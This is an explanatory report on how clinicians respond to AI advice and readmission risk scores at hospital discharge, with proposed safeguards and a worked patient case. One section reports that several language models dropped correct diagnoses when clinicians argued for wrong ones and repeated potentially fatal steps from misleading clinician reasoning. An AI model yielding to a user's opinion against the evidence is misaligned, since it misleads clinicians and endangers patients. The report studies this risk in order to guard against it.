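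### When clinicians keep their own view

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) found that clinicians could identify and ignore an AI's incorrect advice. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals read 12 cases and decided whether each patient could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets, often a step towards going home. They saw the usual clinical information for every case and an AI recommendation for some. Many decisions were the same with and without the AI. The clinicians opened its explanations only 9% of the time, so the explanations were probably not why they could spot its mistakes.

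When the AI did influence these clinicians, it made them more likely to take the cautious option of leaving the patient on the drip. If doctors responded to readmission scores the same way, a high score might delay some discharges while a low one would have little effect. The X-ray experiment suggests instead that a low score could mislead doctors, since false reassurance led radiologists to miss cancers. But those radiologists had only a single image and no patient history, while the British clinicians had much more information to check the advice against.

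Doctors also override low-risk scores in real emergency departments. The HEART score estimates the danger to patients with chest pain from their history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test. According to *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, doctors admitted 6.3% of patients with low-risk scores. After adjustment for the score and major illnesses, these patients had more than five times the odds of a major cardiac event within 30 days.

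The doctors had evidently noticed something the score did not fully capture. Admitted patients may also have had more tests, which could have found events that would have gone unnoticed at home. The study cannot show how often a low score led a doctor to send home a patient who should have stayed.

The largest set of records from routine practice concerns blood clots in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from one American health system as it introduced an AI tool. Radiologists agreed with the tool 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one.

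Most patients scanned for a suspected clot do not have one, so two independent readers would also agree on most of the negative scans. This pattern is therefore weak evidence that doctors trust reassurance more than alarms. The change over time is more suggestive. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots reported by the tool in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or stopped checking it as carefully, and the study cannot show which.

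Even after five years of AI use, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the tool reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Even the radiologists who engaged most with the tool moved the cursor over only 45% of its alerts. They agreed with 81% of the reported clots, as did those who engaged least, while radiologists in between agreed with 91%. A doctor can therefore disagree with a computer after checking its output carefully or after barely looking at it.

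Many staff at Duke ignored the readmission score. Ignoring a score protects patients when it is wrongly low, but they also lose any benefit from a correct high score. A coloured label may be harder to ignore than a pop-up alert because doctors see it on the patient list without opening anything.

### What makes deference more likely

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. As a model becomes more reliable, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to notice.

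A readmission score can seem reliable without adding much information. At the middle threshold in Lucerne, only about one in 30 patients with a low-risk label returned, but returns were rare among all patients there. A doctor who relied on the label to discharge patients would therefore seldom see it fail. The doctor would also miss some failures, because they would rarely hear about patients who died at home or went to another hospital.

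Seeing the AI's result first seems to influence radiologists less when the finding is serious. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, for findings that needed immediate care, agreement with the AI's positive result was 67% among radiologists who saw it first and 65% among those who saw it later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating.

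If the same is true on a ward, few doctors would rely on a green label to send home a patient who is gasping in bed. The 72-year-old is at greater risk of a wrong decision because the patient looks comfortable at rest and struggles only when walking. A busy doctor could easily attribute that difficulty to age or a few days in bed, and the low score would seem to support that explanation.

Who saw the problem probably also matters. A doctor who has just watched the patient stop for breath has strong evidence against the low score. If a nurse saw it at 6 a.m. and the doctor only reads "mild breathlessness on exertion" at 11, the doctor may give the note less weight than the low-risk label beside it.

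### Reports from hospital wards

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how an alert can outweigh a nurse's observation, at least for a time. Adam Hart, a nurse at a Nevada hospital, was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start fluids through a drip. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

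The hospital would not comment on the case but said AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. Hart's objection succeeded partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

Other nurses described alerts that took up their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false alarms, yet hospital policy required staff to check each one. UC Davis Health used a chest sensor that gave vague warnings about changes in vital signs, but dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said nurses were already spotting the sickest patients faster.

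All these alerts came with an instruction that a nurse could question or refuse. A low readmission score comes with none, so a nurse worried about the 72-year-old would have to object without being asked, perhaps after a case manager had already booked the transport home.

Patel calls the problem an "error of deference" and reports seeing doctors start antibiotics because of an alert when the patient's condition did not clearly suggest infection. Dr Brodkin, who defends the software, replies that tired and interrupted doctors also make mistakes without it. They may fix on an early diagnosis, and an alert can prompt them to reconsider. Neither doctor gives figures. Brodkin's argument is persuasive for alerts that point out something a doctor may have missed. But a low readmission score does not point out a possible problem, so it is more likely to confirm a hasty decision than to interrupt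 one.

Wrong computer output has changed the treatment of real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Documented cases involving a low readmission score are scarce. The closest comes from a family doctor who blogs as A Country Doctor. A farmer whose readmission score was low had gone to hospital with half a dozen broken ribs after rolling his tractor. The day before he went home, an X-ray showed that part of his left lung had lost air and might be developing an infection. He told the family doctor he had been coughing up yellow phlegm since his first day in hospital. At the follow-up visit he was pale and frail, with almost no breath sounds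 on the left. A new X-ray showed a massive pneumonia, and the family doctor sent him back to hospital.

The account does not show that the score caused the discharge. It leaves unclear whether the hospital's doctors saw the score and what they thought of the last X-ray. They might have sent him home just as early without the model, and even an accurate model gives low scores to some patients who come back. The family doctor also wrote the account after learning how the case turned out.

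A Swedish team has planned an experiment that would address the question more directly. The protocol, *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure*, describes giving 12 doctors and nurses 20 scenarios about discharging heart failure patients, to see whether a readmission tool changes their decisions. No results seem to have appeared. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. It would also need scenarios that pair a breathless patient with a low score to show whether the score can outweigh the breathlessness.

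## Deciding when the score and the clinician disagree

A doctor who resists a misleading score can still be wrong about which patients will be readmitted. Before a hospital decides whether to follow the score or the doctor when they disagree, it needs to know how often each is right about the same patients. Researchers at Parkland Hospital, a large public hospital in Dallas, made that comparison.

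### Doctors and a model at Parkland

In *Man vs. Machine*, Nguyen, Washington and colleagues (2021) questioned 106 clinicians, nearly all doctors, in autumn 2017. On the day a patient was likely to go home, the clinician rated the chance of readmission from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's score. The researchers later calculated that score from 24 inputs in the patient's record and checked for readmissions at 80 hospitals in the region. Of 1,183 stays, 246 (20.8%) led to a readmission.

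Doctors' ratings of 4 or 5 counted as high risk, as did model scores in the top two of five bands. The researchers also fitted a regression that combined the model's score with the doctor's rating.

| | Doctors | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity | 43.9% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Specificity | 79.0% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
| Patients with a high-risk label | 305 | 664 | 473 |
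| Of these, returned | 108 (35.4%) | 185 (27.9%) | 161 (34.0%) |
| Patients with a low-risk label | 878 | 519 | 710 |
| Of these, returned | 138 (15.7%) | 61 (11.8%) | 85 (12.0%) |

The patient counts are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities. The paper reports slightly higher return rates for the model's two groups, 28.5% and 12.1%.

The doctors and the model ranked patients equally well overall, so the gap in sensitivity mostly reflects their different thresholds for high risk. The model rated more than half of the patients as high-risk, while the doctors rated about a quarter that way. A doctor's high-risk rating was stronger evidence that a patient would return than a high score was (likelihood ratio 2.1 versus 1.5). But a low score was more reassuring than a doctor's low rating (0.5 versus 0.7).

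The doctors also rated their own confidence. When they felt sure, they and the model both had an AUROC of 0.70. When they felt unsure, their AUROC was 0.59 and the model's was 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor who is unsure about a patient therefore gains little by deferring to the score, because the model also ranks those patients poorly.

Nguyen and colleagues expected doctors to do better than the model because they know more about patients' lives. But when doctors named a social problem, mental illness or substance use as the main risk, the model was slightly more accurate. They also cite two smaller comparisons, with 164 and 359 patients, in which clinicians and risk tools again performed about equally. The clinicians' AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, and the tools' were 0.56 and 0.62.

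The regression that combined the doctors' predictions with the model's was significantly better than either alone. The researchers don't describe testing it on new patients, so the real gain may be a little smaller.

### The patients they disagreed about

The doctors and the model gave the same label to only 56.7% of patients. The totals below use the published figures to estimate what happened to the rest. They are approximate because two reported measures of agreement don't quite match.

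| Doctor's label | Model's label | Patients | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | about 440 | 38 (9%) |
| High | Low | about 80 | 23 (27–30%) |
| Low | High | about 440 | 100 (23%) |
| High | High | about 225 | 85 (38%) |

The 72-year-old resembles the 80 or so patients who worried their doctors despite a low score. More than a quarter of those patients were readmitted, about three times the 9% rate among patients whom neither doctor nor model flagged. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%, but even 20% is well above 9%.

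This comparison is the most useful evidence on disagreements between the score and the clinician, although it is indirect. The doctors were predicting readmission, and their worry may not have come from a physical finding. They were also preparing to send these patients home, so the comparison excludes anyone they considered too ill to leave.

### Transplant experts who never saw the patient

Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, combined human and computer predictions in a different way. They used the records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, 23.0% of which were followed by a readmission within 30 days. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.840 on these data.

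The researchers then asked 38 clinicians to estimate the risk for 83 of the same patients, which produced 125 ratings. They fitted a simple regression to these ratings and used it to estimate how an expert would have rated every patient. Adding this estimate as an input to the boosted trees raised the AUROC to 0.864. The estimate alone had an AUROC of only 0.571.

We can learn little from the improvement about the value of examining a patient. The clinicians saw only the data that the model had, and nobody examined the patients for the study. The regression that imitated the clinicians used six facts already in the record, including age, weight for height and average blood sugar. The extra input therefore contained no new information about any patient, and probably helped by summarising existing data. An observation such as breathlessness could add new information, but the study did not test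 this.

Unlike the Parkland doctors, the transplant clinicians tended to rate risk higher than the model did. Seeing the model's estimate changed their ratings only a little. For patients who were later readmitted, 16 of 24 ratings were below the model's estimate before the clinicians saw it, and 14 of 24 were below it afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.55 for the clinicians' own ratings, so the clinicians' reluctance to follow the model probably made them somewhat less accurate.

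### The 72-year-old with two unstable vital signs

Suppose that the breathless 72-year-old has a heart rate of 104 and a breathing rate of 26 on the day of discharge, and that a model like Parkland's labels the patient low risk. Of the Parkland patients with that label, 11.8% returned. In the Texas study of vital signs, Nguyen and colleagues found a likelihood ratio of 1.8 for death or readmission in patients with two or more instabilities. The calculation has three steps:

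- A risk of 11.8% is odds of 0.118 ÷ 0.882 = 0.134.
- Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.241.
- Odds of 0.241 are a risk of 0.241 ÷ 1.241, or about 19%.

This is close to the 20.8% readmission rate for all Parkland patients, so at first sight the two signs offset nearly all the reassurance from the label. For death within 30 days, a starting risk of 1.6% (the Texas average) and a likelihood ratio of 3.03 give a risk of about 4.7%.

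Both results are rough because the 11.8% includes only readmissions, while the ratio of 1.8 also includes deaths. Using the ratio for readmission alone, 1.5, gives a risk of about 17%.

The Parkland model, which Nguyen, Makam and colleagues built and describe in *Predicting All-Cause Readmissions Using Electronic Health Record Data From the Entire Hospitalization* (2016), already used vital signs. Each unstable vital sign at discharge multiplies the model's odds of readmission by 1.25, so two multiply them by about 1.56, slightly more than the ratio of 1.5 from the Texas study. If both readings were in the record when the software calculated the score, the score already includes them, and the risk of readmission stays at about 12%. This correction is only approximate, because vital signs overlap with other inputs.

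LACE is a better starting point because it doesn't use vital signs and it predicts the combined risk of death or readmission. The patient's score of 8 corresponds to a risk of 8.7%, and applying the ratio of 1.8 raises that to about 15%.

| Starting risk | Likelihood ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parkland low-risk label, 11.8% | 1.8 (death or readmission) | 19% |
| Parkland low-risk label, 11.8% | 1.5 (readmission) | 17% |
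| Parkland low-risk label, 11.8% | About 1 (readmission, adjusted for double counting) | 12% |
| LACE score of 8, 8.7% | 1.8 (death or readmission) | 15% |
| Texas average, 1.6% | 3.03 (death) | 4.7% |

The estimate for death does not use the score. It starts from the average death rate for all the Texas patients, so the multiplication just gives back the rate observed among those with two or more instabilities. The Parkland score could not have refined the estimate, because its developers excluded patients who died after discharge. The estimate may also be too high for someone going home, since only 1.6% (about nine) of the patients with two instabilities who went home died.

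The patients in the two studies also differed. Parkland's were 54 on average, and 31% of them had an unstable vital sign at discharge, compared with 19% in the Texas study. Neither group was made up of older heart failure patients with low scores. Even so, the figures suggest that how much two unstable signs matter depends on the model. The signs add a good deal to a low LACE score, which ignores them, but little to the readmission risk from a model that already includes them. Even that model does not estimate the risk of death. None of the figures shows how much another day in hospital would lower either risk.

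### A score may add concern but not cancel a hold

A clinical hold is a clinician's recorded reason for delaying a discharge until someone has explained or treated a finding. A sensible rule is that a high score can be a reason to re-examine a patient who seemed ready to leave, but a low score can't be a reason to end a hold, such as one on a patient who is short of breath.

The main argument for the rule is that a low score is not evidence against the finding. A model with no input for breathlessness gives the same score whether or not the patient is breathless. Even if the model does use breathlessness, the patient may still have fluid in the lungs that another day of treatment would clear. In either case, the doctor still has a symptom to investigate, because a favourable average among past patients does not explain it.

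British hospitals already let a clinician's concern override a score that measures the patient's present condition. The National Early Warning Score adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with extra points for patients on oxygen. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a bedside professional's concern that a patient needs more care "should always override the NEWS" and lead to an urgent review, whatever the score. There is less reason to let a readmission score overrule a clinician, since it often leaves out all six measurements.

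The precedent covers stepping up care and does not directly address discharge. The College also accepts that staff can use improving scores as a guide to monitoring a patient less often as discharge approaches. But those scores are reassuring because they come from repeated measurements of the patient, which a readmission score does not provide.

The Parkland figures partly test the rule. If the hospital had let a low score override the doctors' concern, it would have dismissed their worry about some 80 patients, 23 of whom came back. Acting on a flag from either the doctor or the model would have caught 208 of the 246 returning patients, or 85%, compared with 75% for the model alone and 44% for the doctors alone.

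Acting on a flag from either the score or the clinician would also have affected about 745 patients, 63% of the total. No hospital could keep that many patients, and most of them did not return. A high score should therefore lead to a second look or closer follow-up, and only a clinician's finding should delay discharge.

No trial seems to have tested the rule on actual discharge decisions. A hospital that adopts it could record every hold on a patient with a low score and count how often staff found something they could treat. If they rarely did, the rule would be using bed-days for little benefit, and the hospital should narrow the findings that justify a hold.

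### If doctors miss so many readmissions, why trust them?

The Parkland doctors missed 138 of the 246 returning patients, more than twice as many as the model did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that doctors may be too optimistic about their own treatment and patients. This is a good reason not to let doctors alone choose who gets follow-up.

The readmissions that doctors missed are a poor reason to ignore them when they are worried. Those misses were all among patients the doctors had rated low risk, and the rule still allows a high score to raise concern about such patients. Of the patients the doctors rated high risk, 35% returned, a larger share than among those with high scores. If doctors tend to be optimistic, their decision to delay a discharge deserves more weight.

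### The harm of extra days

A stronger objection is that waiting in hospital is dangerous, because patients can catch infections, lose strength in bed or develop clots. In the data used to build the Parkland model, patients who caught *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, during their stay had twice the odds of readmission. Pressure sores and clots that developed in hospital also predicted readmission.

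These three complications affected at most 2.4% of stays, and the median stay was four days, so the risk was roughly 0.6% a day if spread evenly. If a complication and a readmission were equally bad, holding a patient for another day would do more good than harm when it lowered the chance of readmission by more than 0.6 percentage points. Treatment that clears fluid from the lungs could plausibly do that, but a day spent waiting for a doctor to return after the weekend probably could not.

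An extra day in hospital probably does more harm for a 72-year-old than the estimate suggests, because the estimate leaves out falls, confusion and muscle loss, as well as the effect on the patient in the emergency department who needs the bed. But complications lengthen stays, so spreading their risk evenly across the days may overstate the danger of one more day for a patient who has had no complications.

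Shorter stays carry risks too. In the Texas study, Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found that after Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount per stay in the 1980s, stays became shorter and the share of patients sent home in an unstable condition rose by 43%. Patients who left with at least one instability had a 60% higher risk of death. But Sharma and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients who left unstable when pneumonia stays became shorter at two Adelaide hospitals in 2020.

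Sharma and colleagues also cite an estimate that premature discharge accounts for about 20% of avoidable readmissions among general medical patients. Most avoidable readmissions therefore have causes that a hold would not remove. The rule is worthwhile only if each hold has a purpose and a time for review.

A model that estimated the benefit of another day in the hospital would help more than an ordinary readmission score. *Readmission Risk Trajectories for Patients With Heart Failure* describes a step toward such a model, using data from a community hospital in Maryland. The researchers recalculated each patient's risk for every day of the stay, as if the patient were leaving that day. If the risk falls from one day to the next, that could support a decision to wait. But it does not prove that waiting lowered the risk, because the estimates compare patients whom doctors treated differently.

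### From the finding to the decision

The following procedure puts the rule into practice. It applies whether a doctor or a nurse notices the problem.

1. **Record the examination first.** The doctor writes down the findings before looking at the score, or at least before discussing it. In the experiment with X-rays of dogs, radiologists who had committed themselves to an answer seldom changed it to match the computer's.

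2. **Name the finding.** "Looks unwell" is hard for the next shift to check. "Stops for breath after eight metres, breathing rate 26, lowest oxygen saturation 90%" is easy to repeat tomorrow.

3. **Look for the cause.** The doctor works through the likely explanations, such as fluid, infection or a clot. If nobody knows whether the breathlessness is new, staff should assume that it is. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) restates this principle for confusion, which staff should treat as new until they can confirm otherwise.

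4. **Ask whether the score used the finding.** The doctor needs to know whether the model has an input for it and when staff last updated that input. Missing data call for particular care. The developers of the Parkland model assumed that missing readings were normal, whereas the College advises staff to consider acting at a lower threshold when a measurement is missing.

5. **Decide what another day is for.** If treatment or a test could change the outcome, the patient stays, and the team sets a time to repeat the examination. If the breathlessness is long-standing and the checks find nothing new, the doctor can end the hold and arrange early follow-up. For patients with chronic respiratory failure, the College recommends individual limits, so that a permanently low oxygen reading doesn't keep setting off alarms.

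6. **Write down why.** The note should give the finding, its likely cause, the plan and the result that would end the hold. The College asks for similar details when a patient deteriorates, including the times of the alert and the response and the seniority of the person who responded.

For the 72-year-old, the note might read: "Patient is newly breathless on walking, and the lung scan shows fluid. Increase the drug that removes fluid and repeat the walk at 9 a.m. The readmission score is low, but it does not include breathing." If the patient walks comfortably the next morning with a normal breathing rate, the doctor ends the hold on discharge and can again use the score to help decide how soon a nurse should call.

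Moving the patient to a nursing facility would not settle whether they are ready to leave hospital. In Texas, 43% of patients with three or more instabilities went to such facilities, compared with 18% of those with none. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the facilities may not be equipped to stabilise these patients, and that some may have needed a longer hospital stay or a discussion about end-of-life care.

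### When the adviser is a language model

LACE has no input for breathlessness, so a doctor can't add that finding to the score. A language model can take account of it if the doctor types it in and asks again, but the doctor's opinion can influence the answer as much as the facts do.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence in 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

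When the reasoning came from an expert, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the right answer. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading reasoning also recommended unsuitable next steps, and clinicians had graded how much harm each could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. The repeated steps appeared as part of the models' own analysis, so a doctor could easily have mistaken them for independent advice.

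Some models also changed their diagnosis when a clinician disagreed. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched from a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length switched much less often, after 26% to 28% of correct challenges and 6% to 7% of wrong ones.

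A model that agrees too readily with users could harm the 72-year-old, and so could one that rarely changes its answer. The first may recommend discharge if the doctor insists that the breathlessness comes from three days in bed. The second may keep its first answer when a nurse correctly objects that the patient was walking normally last week.

A clinician can't reliably keep a model from dropping a correct diagnosis by choosing the right style of argument. GPT-5 without extended reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons (46%) than when the clinician gave none (17%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 43% when the clinician gave reasons and 74% when the clinician gave none.

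Admitting uncertainty worked better. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning, GPT-5 regained the 10.4 points of accuracy it had lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. However, the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs was more effective against potentially fatal steps. The share of them that remained fell from 32% to 5%, while 73% of the helpful steps were kept. In a discharge decision, the lung scan could be one of the helpful steps removed, so staff would still have to compare the filtered list with their own.

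Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use compliant models to get the model's opinion before sharing their own. At discharge, the doctor could enter the walking distance, breathing rate and oxygen saturation without saying whether the patient is fit to go. If the doctor's examination was already on record, neither opinion could shape the other. As with a score, the model's answer could add concern, but an answer that the patient can leave could not end a hold on discharge.

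This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The cases were diagnostic puzzles with no discharge decision, and the researchers varied the clinician's reasoning but not the bedside findings. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A hospital that tries such an adviser should keep the model's first and final answers and whatever the clinician typed in between. A reviewer could then see whether the model changed its answer because of a new finding or because the clinician repeated an opinion.

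## Safeguards in the software, on the ward and after discharge

A rule that a low score cannot end a clinical hold will not help the 72-year-old if the screen still shows a green label and nobody knows who can delay the discharge. Hospitals can build the rule into their software and ward routines. The table lists ten safeguards. Researchers have tested only three of them at discharge, including one in an emergency department. The other seven are untested or come from other settings.

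| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Tested at discharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement of permitted use | Staff use a follow-up score to free beds | No, untested |
| No "safe to discharge" label | Staff read a low score as an instruction | No, borrowed from simulated crisis calls |
| Inputs shown with their age | Old or absent data look current | No, borrowed from interviews about other tools |
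| No score when key inputs are missing | The model treats a blank as normal | No, borrowed from written cases about treatment |
| Stop for unstable vital signs | Staff overlook an abnormal reading | Yes, in an emergency department |
| Examination recorded before the score appears | The score influences the doctor's findings | No, borrowed from diagnosis |
| Hold open to any team member, resolved by a named senior | A nurse's concern gets no answer | No, borrowed from rapid-response teams |
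| No penalty for overriding | Staff agree with the score to protect themselves | No, indirect evidence only |
| Patient's own report | The chart misses what the patient feels | Yes, on hospital wards |
| Early contact and return instructions | Nobody notices trouble at home | Yes, with mixed results |

### What the screen shows

A statement of permitted use sets out how staff may use the score. It might read: "Use this score to choose follow-up. It does not include breathlessness. A low score is not a reason to discharge a patient or end a hold." Such a statement is easy to write, but no study seems to have tested one. It should appear beside the score, because new staff may never see it if it is kept only in a policy folder.

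The wording of a model's output also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some clinicians saw advice from a language model that the researchers had biased against African-American and Muslim men. Clinicians who saw no advice showed no such bias. When the model's advice was an instruction to call the police, the odds that clinicians did so were about 1.5 times as high for these men as for others. The difference disappeared when the same model only flagged a risk of violence.

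The flag appeared only for high-risk calls, and the screen showed nothing for the rest. A readmission tool could work the same way, marking high scores but not adding a green label or the words "safe to discharge" to low ones. The experiment does not show whether a bare "5%" would still reassure a doctor. Patients with no score would also need a separate mark, so that staff did not mistake a missing score for a low one.

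Showing the inputs and when each was recorded helps a doctor see why a score is low. For the 72-year-old, the display might read, "Breathing rate 18, measured yesterday at 9.40 p.m. Breathlessness not used." A doctor who has just counted 26 breaths a minute would know that the score is out of date. Epic's software can probably show some of this already, since Gallagher and colleagues published a screenshot of Duke's patient list that includes the risk variables, blurred at Epic's request.

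The evidence for this safeguard is thin. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through written cases with AI tools and interviewed them. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and information hidden behind several layers of menus. Visual displays helped them inspect and criticise the AI's reasoning. The inputs should therefore be in plain view, especially as the British clinicians in the antibiotic experiment rarely opened the AI's explanations.

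The times on the screen may also be wrong. At the hospital described in *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration*, staff typed in vital signs and discharge times when their work allowed, so the researchers could not tell how long before discharge the last readings were taken. The software can reliably show how old a reading is only if staff or the monitor record when it was taken.

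### When readings are missing

Models often treat a missing reading as normal. The software could instead withhold the score until someone enters the reading, but a withheld score can also mislead.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for COPD. When the model was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Their accuracy fell between those two figures, and they left more conditions untreated than clinicians did without any AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their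 practice.

These clinicians may have taken the lack of output from the model as a "no", even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that. A doctor could make the same mistake with a blank readmission score. A better message would state what is missing and tell staff to measure it, such as "No score. No breathing rate since 9 p.m. Count it now." Nobody seems to have tested that wording.

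The share of patients left without a score depends on how well a hospital keeps its records. About one patient in seven would have had no score in the pneumonia study by Sharma and colleagues, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the Texas study.

*A Discharge Vital Sign Documentation Improvement Initiative in the Pediatric Emergency Department* describes how one department raised the share of children with vital signs recorded at discharge from 22% to 85% without making visits longer. The share of children who came back within 72 hours did not change, so the project does not show that the extra measurements made discharge safer.

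### A stop for unstable vital signs

An alert at the moment of discharge can catch an abnormal reading that everyone has overlooked. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which usually let the user continue after acknowledging the alert, from hard stops, which block the next step, sometimes until the user has consulted an expert.

In December 2014, an emergency department in Cleveland introduced a soft stop, a warning that clinicians can override. It appeared when a clinician tried to print discharge papers for a patient whose last recorded vital signs were abnormal. *A Computer-Assisted Process to Reduce Discharge of Emergency Department Patients* (2016) compares 2,179 patients from the two months before with 1,485 from the two months after. The share of patients who left with an abnormal vital sign fell from 9.7% to 7.8%. These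 figures exclude high blood pressure, which the department's doctors mostly do not treat.

Most of the improvement came from fewer discharges with a fast heart rate. Fast breathing at discharge, the sign that matters most for the 72-year-old, did not become less common. The comparison had no control group, and an early influenza season may have raised heart rates in the first period. The software did not record how clinicians responded, and *A Computer-Assisted Process to Reduce Discharge of Emergency Department Patients* does not report deaths or return visits. The department later removed the alert for high blood pressure because it served no purpose.

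On a ward, the stop should check the worst reading of the past 24 hours. The Cleveland alert checked only the latest set of readings, so a single repeat measurement could clear it.

Alerts would not work as a safeguard if clinicians got too many of them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month in inpatient care and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or less than five seconds per alert. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Making an alert harder to override can also be dangerous. The same review describes an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in patients' treatment.

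A hospital could therefore use a soft stop for one unstable vital sign and a hard stop for two or more. A senior doctor could lift the hard stop after examining the patient. In Texas, 16.1% of patients left with one unstable vital sign and 2.6% with two or more. At those rates, a hospital with 20 medical discharges a day would have about three soft stops a day and one hard stop every two days. The hospital would need exceptions for patients who are going home to die, who insist on leaving, or whose oxygen level is always low.

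### The examination comes before the score

If the software hides the score until the doctor has saved that day's examination, the score cannot influence what the doctor looks for. Case managers could still see it earlier, because they need it to arrange follow-up.

People who record their own opinion first can still be influenced by the computer's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology practitioners estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with AI. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own independent one. More experienced practitioners seemed to rely on the AI less. Practitioners relied on it more under time pressure, so a ward would do better to examine the patient in the morning than when the transport is already waiting.

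There is also evidence against this safeguard. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who answered first. But that AI alone outperformed doctors working without it, and it had been given the whole case. A readmission score predicts readmission, not the diagnosis or next steps, and may not include any information about the patient's breathing, so doctors gain less from seeing it early.

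Recording the examination before showing the score also helps later reviews. If the examination has its own timestamp, a reviewer can tell what the doctor had found before seeing the score. The drawbacks are a short delay and the temptation to type a token examination note just to reveal the score.

### What the patient reports

Weiss, Yakusheva and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units*, tested whether asking nurses and patients about readiness for discharge reduces returns to hospital. Each of 33 hospitals used the assessment on one ward and kept another as a control. The hospitals tried three versions of the assessment in turn, for four months each. The trial covered 144,868 patients, including those from a baseline period.

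In the first version, the nurse rated the patient from 0 to 10 on eight items, including physical readiness, energy and expected help at home. In the second, the patient filled in a matching form, which the nurse read before rating. The third version also required nurses to record an action whenever either form scored below 7.

No version consistently reduced returns across all the wards. With the nurse's form alone, readmissions rose by 1.0 percentage point, while emergency visits and short observation stays fell by 1.2 points. The version with the patient's form lowered readmissions by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.2) on wards that had started with high readmission rates, but readmissions rose by 1.4 points on the other wards. Part of this difference may have arisen because wards with unusually high rates tend to improve by themselves and wards with low rates tend to get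 worse. Comparison with the control wards should have corrected for much of that effect.

The third version had no significant effect on readmissions. The average nurse rating rose from 8.20 to 8.60 when low ratings began to require paperwork, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that some nurses raised their ratings to avoid the paperwork. Patients' ratings rose too, by about half as much, so some of the increase in nurses' ratings may have been real.

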